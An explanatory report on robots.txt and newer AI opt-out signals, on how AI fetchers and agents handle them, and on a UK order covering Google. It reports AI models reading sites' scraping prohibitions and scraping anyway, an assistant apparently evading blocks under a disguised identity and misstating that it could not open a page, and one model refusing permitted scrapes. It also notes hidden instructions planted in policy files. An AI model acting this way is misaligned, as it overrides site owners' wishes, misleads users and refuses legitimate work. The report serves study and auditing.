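Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* found that 12.7 per cent of about 11,100 heavily visited sites disallow at least one AI crawler by name in robots.txt, and 1.8 per cent explicitly allow one. Zyte sells web-scraping services, so it has an interest in how open the web appears.

Zyte counts a further 27.2 per cent of sites that disallow every bot through the asterisk group, which would mean that about 40 per cent of sites refuse AI agents. That is probably too high, because a site that turned away every bot would largely drop out of search engines unless it readmitted them by name. Zyte's count may also include rules that close only part of a site. Chen and colleagues found a lower share in a smaller sample. Of the popular sites they picked for part of their study, 1,272 responded normally to their server, and 1,179 of those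 had a robots.txt file that admitted the team's own downloader and the page fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. The other 7 per cent refused at least one of the five. This figure is probably somewhat low, because it leaves out sites that block unfamiliar software at the server.

Site owners refuse GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, more often than any other AI crawler, but estimates of how often depend heavily on the sample. Zyte found a refusal on 8.4 per cent of the sites in its sample. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* reports that almost 21 per cent of the 1,000 most popular sites in its sample had a rule for GPTBot in July 2025, though a rule can also be a permission. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report*, which uses Cloudflare's public data, puts refusals at 12.8 per cent of robots.txt files on 5 October 2026 and 21.5 per cent on 30 November. It is unlikely that so many owners changed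 their minds in eight weeks. Cloudflare's counts had dropped just as abruptly in September, apparently because the sample changed, and the November rise may have the same cause.

Publishers opt out much more often than other sites. TollBit's *State of the Bots* covers publishers that use the company's tools to monitor and charge AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, 52.5 per cent of its American sites disallowed GPTBot, compared with 45.8 per cent in Europe and 13.5 per cent in the Asia-Pacific region. Far fewer sites disallow the newer user-triggered fetchers. In the first half of 2026, according to TollBit figures reported by Search Engine Journal, 9 per cent of European sites disallowed Claude-User and 13 per cent disallowed Perplexity-User. In North America, the figure was 26 per cent for each.

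Most site owners don't do the work of keeping such a list of bot names. Thunderbit's *How robots.txt Became the Web’s Policy Mess* found readable robots.txt files on 6,638 of 10,000 leading domains. The median file had 31 lines, but 240 sites named at least 50 different bots, and 110 of those named at least 100.

### Newer signals, some of them only on paper

Of the newer signals, Cloudflare's Content Signals probably appears on the most sites, because Cloudflare adds it to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. In August 2025, Cloudflare counted more than 2.5 million websites that used its managed file or its blocking rule to refuse AI training. But the managed file leaves the signal for AI input blank, so millions of sites can publish Content Signals without stating a preference about retrieval.

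Two other signals have mostly not been put into practice, and a newspaper that added either one to its file today would probably see no change for now. An owner can already publish a Content-Usage line with `ai-use=n`, but the IETF group may still redefine or delete that term. Four large companies back the shared training token, but none has given a start date before 2027.

TDMRep has a finished specification but, going by Bitkom's estimate of under 3 per cent, few users.

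Publishing a file also does not mean AI systems will look at it. Many sites now have an llms.txt file, which is a guide to the site's content for AI models, not an opt-out. PPC Land reports that the number of these files has grown almost ninefold, but that 97 per cent of them receive no requests from AI systems.

### Three ways a refusal can fail

Suppose the newspaper disallows ChatGPT-User and then finds in its server log that ChatGPT-User has fetched the pool article anyway. There are three possible explanations:

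1. The software never requested robots.txt.
2. It read the refusal, but the company or the model decided that the refusal did not apply to this request.
3. It read the refusal, had no reason to think it did not apply, and fetched the article regardless.

The newspaper can often detect the first failure, because its log also records requests for robots.txt, but it can't use the log to tell the other two apart. When a fetcher never requests the file, the newspaper also can't tell from the log whether the company was careless or decided in advance that refusals don't apply to its fetcher.

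Few developers have said publicly how their agents handle opt-outs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The developers of six state that their crawlers respect robots.txt. For 16, the researchers found no clear statement about robots.txt or any other aspect of the agent's behavior on websites. Many of these 16 are business products that reach the web through another company's scraper or search service, so the developer may not control the software that would have to read robots.txt.

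The six promises cover crawlers and may not extend to an agent carrying out a task for a user. Staufer and colleagues worked from documents and did not test any agent, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. They also checked whether a website could recognise each agent. Seven had a published name and network addresses that a site could verify, and six looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's browsing agent, signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm who sent them.

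### Which agents read robots.txt

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence of which fetchers check the file at all. Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, they ran two websites with the same pages, one behind Cloudflare's network and one without it, to make sure Cloudflare wasn't affecting the results. They asked questions about the pages through the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, and by hand in ten consumer apps: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Mistral's Le Chat, Qwen, Meta AI, Perplexity and Copilot.

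Besides planting the unguessable codes in each page, the team added a tag to every address to identify the service under test. This let them trace a page request to xAI, for example, even though xAI's fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary browser. They left Google out of the main comparison because its page-reading tool failed too often on their sites.

Anthropic's Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9 per cent of its page requests. It fetched the file no more than a second before its first page, then relied on that copy for 60 to 70 minutes. If a newspaper disallowed Claude-User in robots.txt at noon, Claude-User might therefore keep reading its articles until about one o'clock.

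The team saw no request for robots.txt from ChatGPT-User. They could not trace one to xAI either, but this is weaker evidence that xAI made none. A request from xAI would have looked like one from any browser, and the team could not identify it by adding a tag to the address of robots.txt, because software works out that address for itself.

The apps mostly behaved like OpenAI's fetcher. One of the ten requested robots.txt before fetching its first page, and five apparently did not. The results for two others were unclear, and the remaining two never fetched a page from the test site.

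The claim in the paper's abstract that OpenAI and xAI "do not honor robots.txt" goes further than the experiment supports. The robots.txt files on both test sites allowed every crawler to fetch every page, so the study shows which fetchers request the file but not whether they would obey a refusal. A fetcher that does not request the file could still obey it if another of the company's crawlers had already collected a copy. The study gives no evidence that OpenAI does this, but does not rule it out.

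When a service answers from a page it already fetched for another customer, it also sends the site no new request that a newly added refusal could stop. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs all reused pages across customers. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat did so in every trial, and Grok did in two of three. Gemini reused a page only for the same login, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched it again.

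Chen and colleagues did not test whether a service discards its stored copy when a site adds a refusal. If a service keeps the copy, the pool article could continue to appear in new answers for about half an hour at OpenAI, and for a day or more at xAI, after the newspaper opts out.

Anthropic's service began following one signal during the study, the `no-store` instruction, which websites can send with a page to tell software not to keep a copy. The service ignored this instruction in tests up to 15 October, but from 17 October it fetched `no-store` pages on the test sites again for every question. It still sometimes answered from old copies of other websites' `no-store` pages. A company can evidently begin to follow an existing signal within days, so results from such tests can go out of date quickly.

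### Which agents stop at a refusal

In August 2025, Cloudflare tested whether Perplexity follows opt-outs, after customers complained that it was still reading sites that had disallowed and blocked its crawlers. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all automated access in robots.txt, and blocked Perplexity's known crawlers at the server. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about these domains, it still described their contents in detail.

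Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared software, Perplexity returned posing as an ordinary browser, from IP addresses it does not list as its own. Cloudflare estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared fetcher.

In the same test, ChatGPT-User read the opt-out and stopped. When Cloudflare replaced the opt-out with a block page, ChatGPT-User stopped again, and Cloudflare saw no further attempts under other names.

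Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for millions of requests that came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler.

The reply seriously challenges Cloudflare's estimate of the scale, which outsiders cannot check. It is less convincing about the test domains, because Perplexity somehow obtained their pages despite two different kinds of refusal. The argument about users might justify disregarding robots.txt, but it is a much weaker defence for returning under another identity after a server block, if that is what happened. Cloudflare sells bot blocking, so it benefits when people believe that robots.txt does not work. But it reported favourably on OpenAI, which suggests that it was not simply trying to make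 every AI company look bad.

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a smaller test with more assistants. The testers pasted two private addresses from one website into chats with each of 12 assistants and asked for a summary of each page and a secret reference number from it. The site's robots.txt allowed one address and disallowed the other. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the disallowed page. Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Le Chat, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, Baidu's ERNIE and Moonshot's Kimi did.

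Of the nine assistants that fetched the disallowed page, only Le Chat used a name that clearly identified it as a declared AI fetcher. The others used generic or undocumented names, posed as browsers, or sent a third party's scraper. A site owner who searched the log for known AI bots would have missed most of them. Asking the assistant is no more reliable, since Search Engine World found from the log that Perplexity had fetched a page it claimed it could not open.

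This was one round of tests on one site, so a single result could easily be due to chance. Perplexity's good result is surprising because the company says its fetcher generally ignores robots.txt.

### TollBit's count of disallowed pages

TollBit's records cover many more sites than these experiments did. For the first half of 2026, it analysed identified bots from 40 operators on the sites of 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. On the European sites, about 15 per cent of the identified page fetchers reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed. A few agents accounted for most of this access, Search Engine Journal reports. ChatGPT-User requested disallowed pages from almost half of the European sites that had refused it by name, and the proportion was similar for Bytespider and Youbot.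 ChatGPT-User did this on the largest number of sites.

TollBit counts every request to a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. Its figures therefore don't distinguish companies that openly exempt user requests from those that promised to obey robots.txt and didn't. They also can't show whether the software had read robots.txt. Because anyone can send a request under the name ChatGPT-User, some of the traffic may come from impostors, unless TollBit checked the network addresses.

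This measure can also make agents look more compliant than they are. PPC Land points out that a fetcher can't break a rule that nobody has written, so a new agent may have few recorded violations only because few site owners have heard of it. Of the European sites, 91 per cent do not disallow Claude-User, so it has had far fewer chances to break a rule than ChatGPT-User.

TollBit sells publishers a paywall for bots and helps them license their articles to AI companies, so it gains if they conclude that robots.txt is useless. Its records are still worth considering, but other companies' data do not support all of its findings. TollBit found that bots scraped the median European site four times as much as the median North American one and ignored its robots.txt file nearly three times as often. Digiday asked two bot-protection companies, Cloudflare and DataDome, and neither saw the same gap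 in scraping. The discrepancy may come from which publishers are TollBit's customers.

According to TollBit's earlier reports, bypasses rose from 3.3 per cent of AI bot requests at the end of 2024 to 13.26 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and, as Digiday reported, 30 per cent in the last quarter of that year. The 15 per cent for early 2026 can't be compared directly with these figures, because it covers only European sites and, as reported, counts fetchers rather than requests. Some of the earlier rise may also have come from publishers disallowing bots that were already visiting, since those bots' visits count as bypasses if they continue.

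The evidence on ChatGPT-User mostly fits OpenAI's December 2025 change to its documentation. Four months earlier, the fetcher stopped when Cloudflare refused it access. In 2026, TollBit recorded it visiting disallowed pages, and Chen and colleagues never saw it request robots.txt.

Two results fit this pattern less well. TollBit classed 42 per cent of ChatGPT-User's requests as bypasses in the last quarter of 2025, and most of that quarter came before the new documentation. ChatGPT-User also did not fetch Search Engine World's disallowed page, although that test is undated and may predate the change.

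### Models that read the rules and fetch anyway

In those tests and records, the company's fetching software usually determined whether robots.txt had any effect. In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested what models do when the decision to comply is left to them. They gave six models a simple tool that fetched any address the model supplied, and told each one to "scrape the landing page" of a popular website. Of the 1,895 sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping in robots.txt, their terms of service, or both. A model counted as complying if it fetched no ordinary content from such a site.

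Imperial and colleagues varied the instruction from a neutral request to a stern legal warning that included the full text of the rules. They also gave some of the same choices to human volunteers. The table shows the percentage of prohibited sites that each avoided.

| | Neutral request | Links to the rules | Rules pasted in, with a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
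| GPT-5.2 | Near 0 | 14.2 | 60.6 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0 | 41.5 | 85.9 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0 | 16.6 | 85.7 | 41.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11 | 7.9 | 59.7 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0 | 4.7 | 62.7 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 1.7 |
| Human volunteers | 48.9 | 57.3 | 65.1 | Not tested |

Models often read the rules and then scraped the site. When GPT-5.2 received links to the rules, it opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service on 82.8 per cent of the sites, but it left only 14.2 per cent of the sites unscraped.

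The models' explanations suggest that many of them misunderstood the rules. Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 violations, and the model gave a reason in 535 of them. In almost 70 per cent of those cases, the model cited robots.txt as permitting scraping and disregarded the terms of service. In another 18.5 per cent, it misread the terms as permission. In under 1 per cent, it dismissed the terms as not legally binding. In most of these 535 cases, then, the model decided, often wrongly, that nothing prohibited the request. The model gave no reason in the other 725 violations, and in some of them it may have understood the rule and ignored it.

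The benchmark is also a harsh test of robots.txt compliance, because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites prohibited scraping only in their terms of service. An agent that obeyed robots.txt perfectly but never read the terms could have scored at most 37 per cent. The benchmark also defined prohibitions broadly, counting any robots.txt file that closed the site to all agents or refused an AI crawler by name. The newspaper's original file refuses only GPTBot and ClaudeBot, so under the robots.txt standard any other software may open the front page. The benchmark would probably have counted that file as prohibiting all six models from doing so.

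Still, the terms of service can't explain all of GPT-5.2's violations. Its score of 14.2 per cent means that it did not scrape about 231 sites. Even if robots.txt had prohibited scraping on all of them, GPT-5.2 scraped at least 371 of the 602 sites with such a file, after opening the file on each one.

Claude seems to have got its high score in the last column by reacting to the suspicious instruction to ignore the rules, not to what the sites' owners wanted. Given the same instruction, it also refused to scrape 98.5 per cent of the sites that had no prohibition.

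The comparison with humans is hard to interpret. Imperial and colleagues recruited 180 people online and asked each to decide whether to press a button that would scrape each of 15 websites. The paper's abstract calls human compliance "comparable" to that of AI agents. This is roughly true after a legal warning, but when the request was neutral, people declined to scrape nearly half of the prohibited sites, while five of the six models scraped almost all of them.

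People also chose not to scrape 38.9 per cent of the sites that did not prohibit it, so much of their compliance was probably general caution about a button marked "scrape". They lost nothing by not pressing it, whereas someone who wants an answer about the swimming pool would go without one. Reading the rules seems to have helped a little, since people who opened the terms of a site that prohibited scraping complied 67.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.7 per cent for those who did not.

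In ScrapeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 almost never left a prohibited site alone after a neutral request, yet in a study by Chen and colleagues, Claude-User checked robots.txt before fetching nearly every page. Chen and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, but the fetching software probably explains more of the difference. Anthropic's fetcher appears to request robots.txt automatically, while the tool in ScrapeBench fetched whatever the model requested.

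A developer who builds an agent on Claude with a different fetcher may therefore lose that check without noticing. While preparing their tests, Chen and colleagues found that when they used Claude Haiku 4.5 through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, OpenRouter's own fetcher requested the page. A newspaper's opt-out naming Claude-User would not have applied to that fetcher, even though the article would still have gone to a Claude model.

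## What software must do to honour an opt-out while answering

An agent can check robots.txt before every request and still violate an opt-out. The opt-out may be in a header sent with the page, or the text may come from a copy stored while answering an earlier user's question. To honour opt-outs in its answers, a service has to track each piece of text from its source to the model and afterwards.

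### The procedure in seven steps

The IETF drafts supply most of the rules for reading a site's preferences, but they leave developers to work out much of the rest, especially what to do with stored copies. A full procedure could look like this:

1. Identify the source. Note the page's final address after any redirects, and whether the text came from the company's own fetcher, a search provider, another agent or the user.
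2. Obtain the signals. Read the site's robots.txt file, the page's header and any statement embedded in the file, before converting the page to plain text.
3. Match path and purpose. Find the rules that cover this address and the category that covers the planned use.
4. Resolve conflicts. Apply any contract with the publisher first. Otherwise, one refusal outweighs any number of permissions.
5. Decide whether the text may enter the model's input. If the publisher's preference is unknown, apply a default that the company chose in advance.
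6. Record the decision with the stored copy, including the signals, the time and the use that the decision covers.
7. Recheck before reusing the copy for another question or a new purpose.

Services differ in when they treat two addresses as the same page. Chen and colleagues found that when they added a slash to the end of an address, xAI reused its stored copy, while OpenAI and Anthropic fetched the page again. Anthropic did reuse its copy when they added a tracking label of the kind newsletters use. A service that treats two addresses as one page must ensure that the same preferences cover both.

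Matching the path has a trap for publishers. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, let a site limit a Content-Usage line to certain paths, and the longest matching path wins. Suppose the newspaper now refuses AI answers as well as training, except for its press releases:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n
Content-Usage: /press/ ai-use=y
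```

Only the general line matches the pool article, so the newspaper refuses both uses of it. For a press release, the line with the longer path applies, and the newspaper allows AI use. But as drafted, that line seems to replace the general one completely, which leaves the newspaper's preference about training on press releases unknown. To refuse training on them, the newspaper would have to repeat `train-ai=n` on the last line.

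Software has to make the decision in step 5 in two stages. It can obey a Disallow rule by never requesting the page. It normally receives an opt-out header only with the page, so it can obey the header only by keeping the text from the model.

Illyes and Thomson attach no usage preferences to pages that a site disallows. If the newspaper disallows the pool article in robots.txt and a model gets the text through a search provider, that file gives the developer no preference about AI use to follow. A newspaper that wants to refuse both fetching and use would do better to send the header too.

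The recheck in step 7 goes beyond what the draft requires. Under the draft, the preferences for a page come from the robots.txt file that was current when the software fetched the page. If the newspaper refuses AI use on Tuesday, a copy fetched on Monday keeps its old status until the software reads the new file and fetches the article again. That is reasonable for a training crawl, which may collect billions of pages. But an answering service chooses its sources anew for each question, so it can check again then.

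### One question, five sources

Suppose a resident asks an assistant when the pool will close and what the council plans to build there. The assistant finds four web pages, and the resident uploads a PDF from a neighbour. The assistant's developer uses the IETF group's September vocabulary and treats an unknown preference as permission to answer but not to train.

| Source | Signals | Decision |
|---|---|---|
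| Council notice | `ai-use=y` | Use it |
| Radio station's report | `train-ai=n` | Use it, and mark the copy as closed to training |
| Newspaper's pool article | `train-ai=n, ai-use=n` | Keep it out of the model's input |
| Reprint of that article on a regional news site | None | Use it |
| Uploaded PDF | None | Use it for this resident only |

The radio station's report gets in only because of the developer's default, since the station has refused training and stated no preference about answers. The newspaper's article stays out, though the assistant can still link to it, because the newspaper has not refused search. The record for that decision might read:

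```
source:    newspaper site, /news/pool-closure
obtained:  4 December 2026, 18:02, own fetcher
signals:   robots.txt (copy attached), no header
use:       input to a generative model
result:    disallowed by ai-use=n
action:    text withheld and copy deleted
```

The procedure's main weakness is that an assistant can follow every step correctly and still pass the newspaper's words to the model through a reprint on a site that stated no preference. Many reprints include a tag with the original page's address, mainly to tell search engines which version to list. An assistant could follow that tag and apply the original site's preferences as well. It could also compare the texts, since software can detect near-identical articles with little computation.

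The assistant can make that comparison only if it has seen the original. In this case it has, because the newspaper allowed it to fetch the article and refused only the use of it. If the newspaper had also disallowed fetching, an assistant that complied would have had nothing to compare the reprint with.

The software can use the PDF for this answer without knowing its origin, because Keller and Thomson exclude from AI use any material that the user directly provides. Its origin would matter if the company wanted to train on the PDF or use it to answer somebody else. Since the company doesn't know who wrote the PDF, it should keep the copy within the resident's account.

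### Added requests and delay

Without the procedure, the assistant makes four requests, one for each web page. If it has no recent copies of the four sites' robots.txt files, the procedure adds a request for each, bringing the total to eight. The headers and the PDF require no extra requests, because the headers arrive with the pages and the PDF is already on the company's servers.

The four checks can run at the same time, so the resident waits only for the slowest site, probably a few tenths of a second at ordinary web speeds. Claude-User requested its first page within a second of requesting robots.txt, which fits this estimate.

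Keeping a copy of robots.txt further reduces the work of checking it. If an assistant fetches 20 newspaper pages an hour and keeps the file for an hour, as Claude-User roughly does, the check adds one request for every 20 pages. If it keeps the file for the 24 hours that the robots.txt standard normally allows, the check adds one request for every 480 pages, but the assistant may take a day to detect a new refusal.

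A research task involves more requests. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Sayyid-Ali and colleagues in which one question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. If every page came from a different, unfamiliar site, the assistant would need up to 40 extra requests for small text files.

Rechecking a stored page can also use little data. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use, lets software check whether a page has changed since its last visit, and the server can confirm that it hasn't without sending the page again. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the fetchers behind the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI programming interfaces never made this check and requested the whole page on return visits.

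Terms of service are the expensive part to check. In their scraping benchmark, Imperial and colleagues cut off each site's terms at 100,000 characters, though most were shorter. At about four characters per token, the unit in which AI companies charge for text, terms of that length would add about 25,000 tokens to the model's input. A developer could avoid paying for those tokens on every question by having a model classify a site's terms once and storing the result.

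### How signals get lost on the way to the model

Many assistants buy passages from a search provider instead of fetching pages themselves, and the provider may return only the text, a title and an address. If the provider leaves out the site's preferences, the developer can read the site's robots.txt, but must also request the page to see its HTTP header. Neither check shows which preferences applied when the provider collected the text. The simplest remedy is a contract that requires the provider to send the preferences with each passage.

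Converting a page to plain text can also remove an opt-out signal. Some publishers describe their articles in JSON-LD, structured data for search engines that readers don't see and that can include a licence. Chen and colleagues found JSON-LD on about 40 per cent of the popular homepages they checked. AI services seem to discard it, so a developer has to check the original page for preferences.

An answer about the pool may also combine stored passages from several pages, such as two sentences from the radio station and one from the council. The system has to attach each page's preferences to every passage taken from it, or it cannot identify which passages to remove when a publisher changes its preferences.

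Opt-outs are harder to honour when agents pass tasks to one another. Suppose the resident's assistant asks a research agent for a briefing on the pool, and the research agent summarises the newspaper's article. The assistant receives the summary without the article's header and perhaps without its address. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a way for agents to agree on terms before they work together. The supplying agent publishes a versioned policy with numbered clauses. The calling agent must record whether it understands and accepts each clause, and then, before each action, log the clause it considered. If the calling agent disputes a clause, the supplier refuses the tasks it governs.

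The research agent's policy could forbid reusing certain passages. But the newspaper is not a party to this agreement, so the recipient of the briefing gets the newspaper's opt-out only if the research agent copies it into the policy or sends it alongside the briefing.

A browsing agent that looks like an ordinary Chrome user still receives the newspaper's Content-Usage header. But browsers do not display headers, so an agent that works from screenshots will not see this one. The software that controls the browser would have to read the header and act on it.

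### Signals on the server and in the file

A publisher can avoid some of these losses by putting the signal in the file itself. TDMRep, a reservation protocol from a W3C community group, also works inside PDFs and e-books. C2PA records can include a statement about data mining with a separate entry for AI inference. The photo metadata that news agencies use also has a field for data mining, but the field's standard values do not let a photographer refuse inference alone.

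| | On the server | In the file |
|---|---|---|
| Covers copies on other sites | No | Yes, unless someone removes it |
| The owner can change it later | Yes, for new fetches | Not in copies that others already hold |
| Software can read it before downloading the file | Yes, in robots.txt | No |
| Works for plain text | Yes | No standard method |
| Survives copying and pasting or a screenshot | No | No |

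Illyes and Thomson expect embedded preferences to be effective because they travel with the work, but note that each file type may need its own method. The lack of any standard method for plain text is a serious limitation for newspapers, because models mostly receive articles as plain text. Embedding suits photographs and PDF reports better, since people share them as whole files.

Embedded signals are also hard to take back. If the newspaper signs a licensing deal with an AI company, it can edit robots.txt the same day, but copies of photographs it marked as closed to AI years ago will still carry the refusal. The company would need a record of the contract to know it can ignore the mark.

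A central registry could in principle cover the plain-text reprint, but someone would have to verify that the person registering the pool article owns it.

### Fixed rules and the model's judgement

A developer can enforce opt-outs in ordinary code that blocks a fetch or withholds the text, or give the rules to the model and rely on its judgement. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) use both methods. They propose that websites publish a file called agent-permissions.json to govern what agents do on a page. Other signals would govern later use of the page's content.

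Some rules in the file apply to particular parts of a page. The newspaper could forbid agents from clicking the button that posts a comment, limit them to ten clicks an hour, or require a person's approval for each click. The software that controls the browser checks the rule before it sends a click and blocks the click if it's forbidden. Other rules are written in ordinary language, such as an instruction not to impersonate an administrator. A program can't easily test whether an agent is following such a rule, so the developer puts the rule in the model's prompt.

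Imperial and colleagues found that a prompt's wording can greatly affect whether a model follows a site's rules. When they pasted the rules into the prompt, GPT-5.2 complied on 73.9 per cent of the sites that prohibited scraping. Adding a stern legal warning lowered its compliance to 60.6 per cent but raised Qwen3 Max's from 2.9 to 13.8 per cent. Newer models may do better, but a developer who relies on a prompt would still need to retest it with each one.

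Their benchmark also suggests that a developer could combine the two methods by having a model label each site's terms and ordinary code enforce the label. To build the benchmark, they had GPT-5.2 classify whether each site's terms and robots.txt file prohibited scraping. In a sample they checked by hand, its labels matched theirs about 98 per cent of the time for terms and 99 per cent for robots.txt. When GPT-5.2 acted as an agent with links to the same kinds of documents, it scraped most of the sites that prohibited scraping. This comparison makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is, because the team had left out sites with conditional rules.

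Natural-language rules also create security risks. A malicious site could hide instructions to the agent in what looks like a policy, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat these files as untrusted input. Users could also paste false terms into a prompt, and the models in the scraping benchmark mostly stopped checking a site's real terms once the prompt contained a pasted version.

Fixed rules are much easier to audit than a model's decisions. If the company has kept the robots.txt file, the header and the version of its code, an auditor can rerun the decision and should get the same result. A model's decision may not repeat exactly, and the reason it gives may not be what caused the decision. Kadaboina proposes that agents log their reasoning before every action, with a cryptographic hash that identifies the exact version of the policy. An auditor could then catch an agent that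 cited a nonexistent clause or ignored part of the policy.

One weakness of these records, which Kadaboina acknowledges, is that the agent writes them about itself. Signatures can show that nobody edited a record later, and an outside ledger can help show when it existed, but neither reveals uses that the company never recorded. To find those, an auditor would need access to the company's systems to compare the log with the text that entered the model.

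### What Web Bot Auth and agents.txt can prove

A website that wants to treat agents differently first has to know which agent is visiting. Anyone can send a request under the name ChatGPT-User, and network addresses are not always more reliable. Chen and colleagues traced 8,286 requests to xAI and found that they came from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks.

The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group, which started in October 2025, is writing a standard that replaces such guesswork with cryptographic signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the current draft. An operator publishes a public key at a fixed address, and its agent signs each request with the matching private key. A header gives the public key's location, and the website uses the key to check the signature. The group planned to submit the standard for approval by the end of April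 2026 but was still working on this draft in September.

A valid signature shows that whoever sent the request holds the operator's private key. The newspaper could then admit OpenAI's signed fetcher and block impostors. The IETF expects bots to identify the company or developer they belong to, or the product they are part of, such as a search engine.

The signature does not identify the resident who asked the question or show what OpenAI will do with the page. The IETF group's charter excludes authenticating end users, defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions and detecting bots that do not take part. A browsing agent that poses as Chrome can leave its requests unsigned, and most human visitors' requests will also be unsigned, so the newspaper can't block unsigned requests without blocking most of its readers.

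*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each request state the agent's identity, the person it represents and its purpose, and that websites publish their conditions in a file called agents.txt. A newspaper might allow agents to fetch articles for individual readers at a modest rate and refuse those that collect articles in bulk. Bandara and colleagues want sites to limit how fast agents read instead of blocking them outright, because they think an agent should have the same access as the person it works for.

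Signed requests that state their purpose would let honest companies and publishers agree on far more than robots.txt allows. But a publisher would have to take the stated purpose on trust. If OpenAI signed a request that gave "answering one reader" as its purpose, the signature would prove that OpenAI had made the statement, not that the statement was true. The signed statement could still be useful evidence if the publisher later accused OpenAI of deception. Naming the person behind each request would also reduce readers' privacy, because websites could see who is reading what, even on pages that need no login.

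### Why a site can see a fetch but not a use

A website's server has to send a page before an assistant can fetch it, but the website isn't involved in what the assistant does with it afterwards. When the assistant puts the pool article into a model's input, stores it or gives it to another agent, this happens on other computers, and HTTP doesn't require them to report back to the website.

Some uses may not appear in the newspaper's log, because one stored copy can serve many answers. The log may also include downloads that were never used in an answer. Chen and colleagues changed a page, saw OpenAI's fetcher download the new version, and found that about 60 per cent of the follow-up answers still gave the old one. A research agent may also open a page, find it irrelevant and drop it. The researchers suggest a header that would mark a request as essential to an answer or merely exploratory.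 The header, too, would rely on the agent's own declaration, and its main purpose would be to let an overloaded server decide which requests to serve first.

Publishers can run their own tests. The newspaper could plant a distinctive, harmless detail in a page that refuses AI use, then ask several assistants about it. If an assistant repeats the detail and its fetcher doesn't appear in the log, the text probably came from a stored copy, another supplier or an undeclared visitor. Passing the test doesn't prove compliance, because an assistant could read the page without repeating the detail.

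## What opt-outs cost publishers and developers

Publishing an opt-out is almost free for a newspaper, but it can later lose the newspaper readers, depending on which company it refuses. A site could block OpenAI's crawlers and keep its place in Google's results, but until 2026 it could not stay out of AI Overviews, the generated answers above those results, without giving up search traffic.

### One crawl for search and AI answers

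Google's crawler, Googlebot, fetches the pool article and adds it to the search index. Google uses that index for both ordinary results and AI Overviews, so a newspaper could not refuse only one of these uses by blocking the crawler. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) compares the controls that site owners have had.

| Control | Keeps a site out of AI Overviews | Cost in ordinary Google results |
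|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot, or a noindex tag | Yes | Pages disappear, or stay listed with no description |
| Tags that forbid or shorten excerpts | Yes | Listings lose their excerpts, and some clicks with them |
| Blocking Google-Extended | No | None |
| Search Console setting, new in 2026 | Yes | None, according to Google |

Using the excerpt tags could greatly reduce a publisher's traffic. In a 2019 Google experiment, displaying search results much as they would appear with these tags cut traffic to news publishers by 45 per cent. Only 0.2 per cent of the listings in Liu's data had no excerpt.

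Economists call this kind of arrangement a tie. A company controls something its trading partners can't do without, and supplies it only if they also accept a second deal. Here, websites needed a place in Google Search, and to get it they had to supply text for AI Overviews. The tie may have hurt publishers who would otherwise have charged for that text. It may also have hurt rival answer services, which have no comparable search traffic to offer and so must pay for articles that Google gets free. But it spared Google from negotiating with millions of sites.

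The education company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske Media sued Google over this in 2025. A US court dismissed both suits in 2026, and both companies have appealed.

### The UK order and Google's new setting

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could act more directly because in October 2025 it had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to set rules for the company's conduct. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, requires Google to let publishers stop it from using text collected for search to train or ground its generative AI. Google must also show publishers how users engage with their pages in AI search features, and attribute their material clearly and accurately. It may not rank a site lower in ordinary results, in Britain or elsewhere, for opting out.

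The order protects publishers in any country, but only for answers that Google shows to users in the UK. Most of it took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer controls for individual pages.

Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block one and see in their logs which had visited. The CMA thought this would be about as effective as a setting but less proportionate. Google would still need oversight, because it could pass pages between its search and AI systems internally. The CMA also declined to require separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google's conversational search), partly because too many options could make the choice harder.

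Google announced its setting on the day of the order. It became available to some British site owners on 17 June and to sites everywhere on 31 August. The setting is in Search Console and includes sites by default. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, if a site opts out, the AI features stop linking to it and stop using its content in answers, generally within a day or two.

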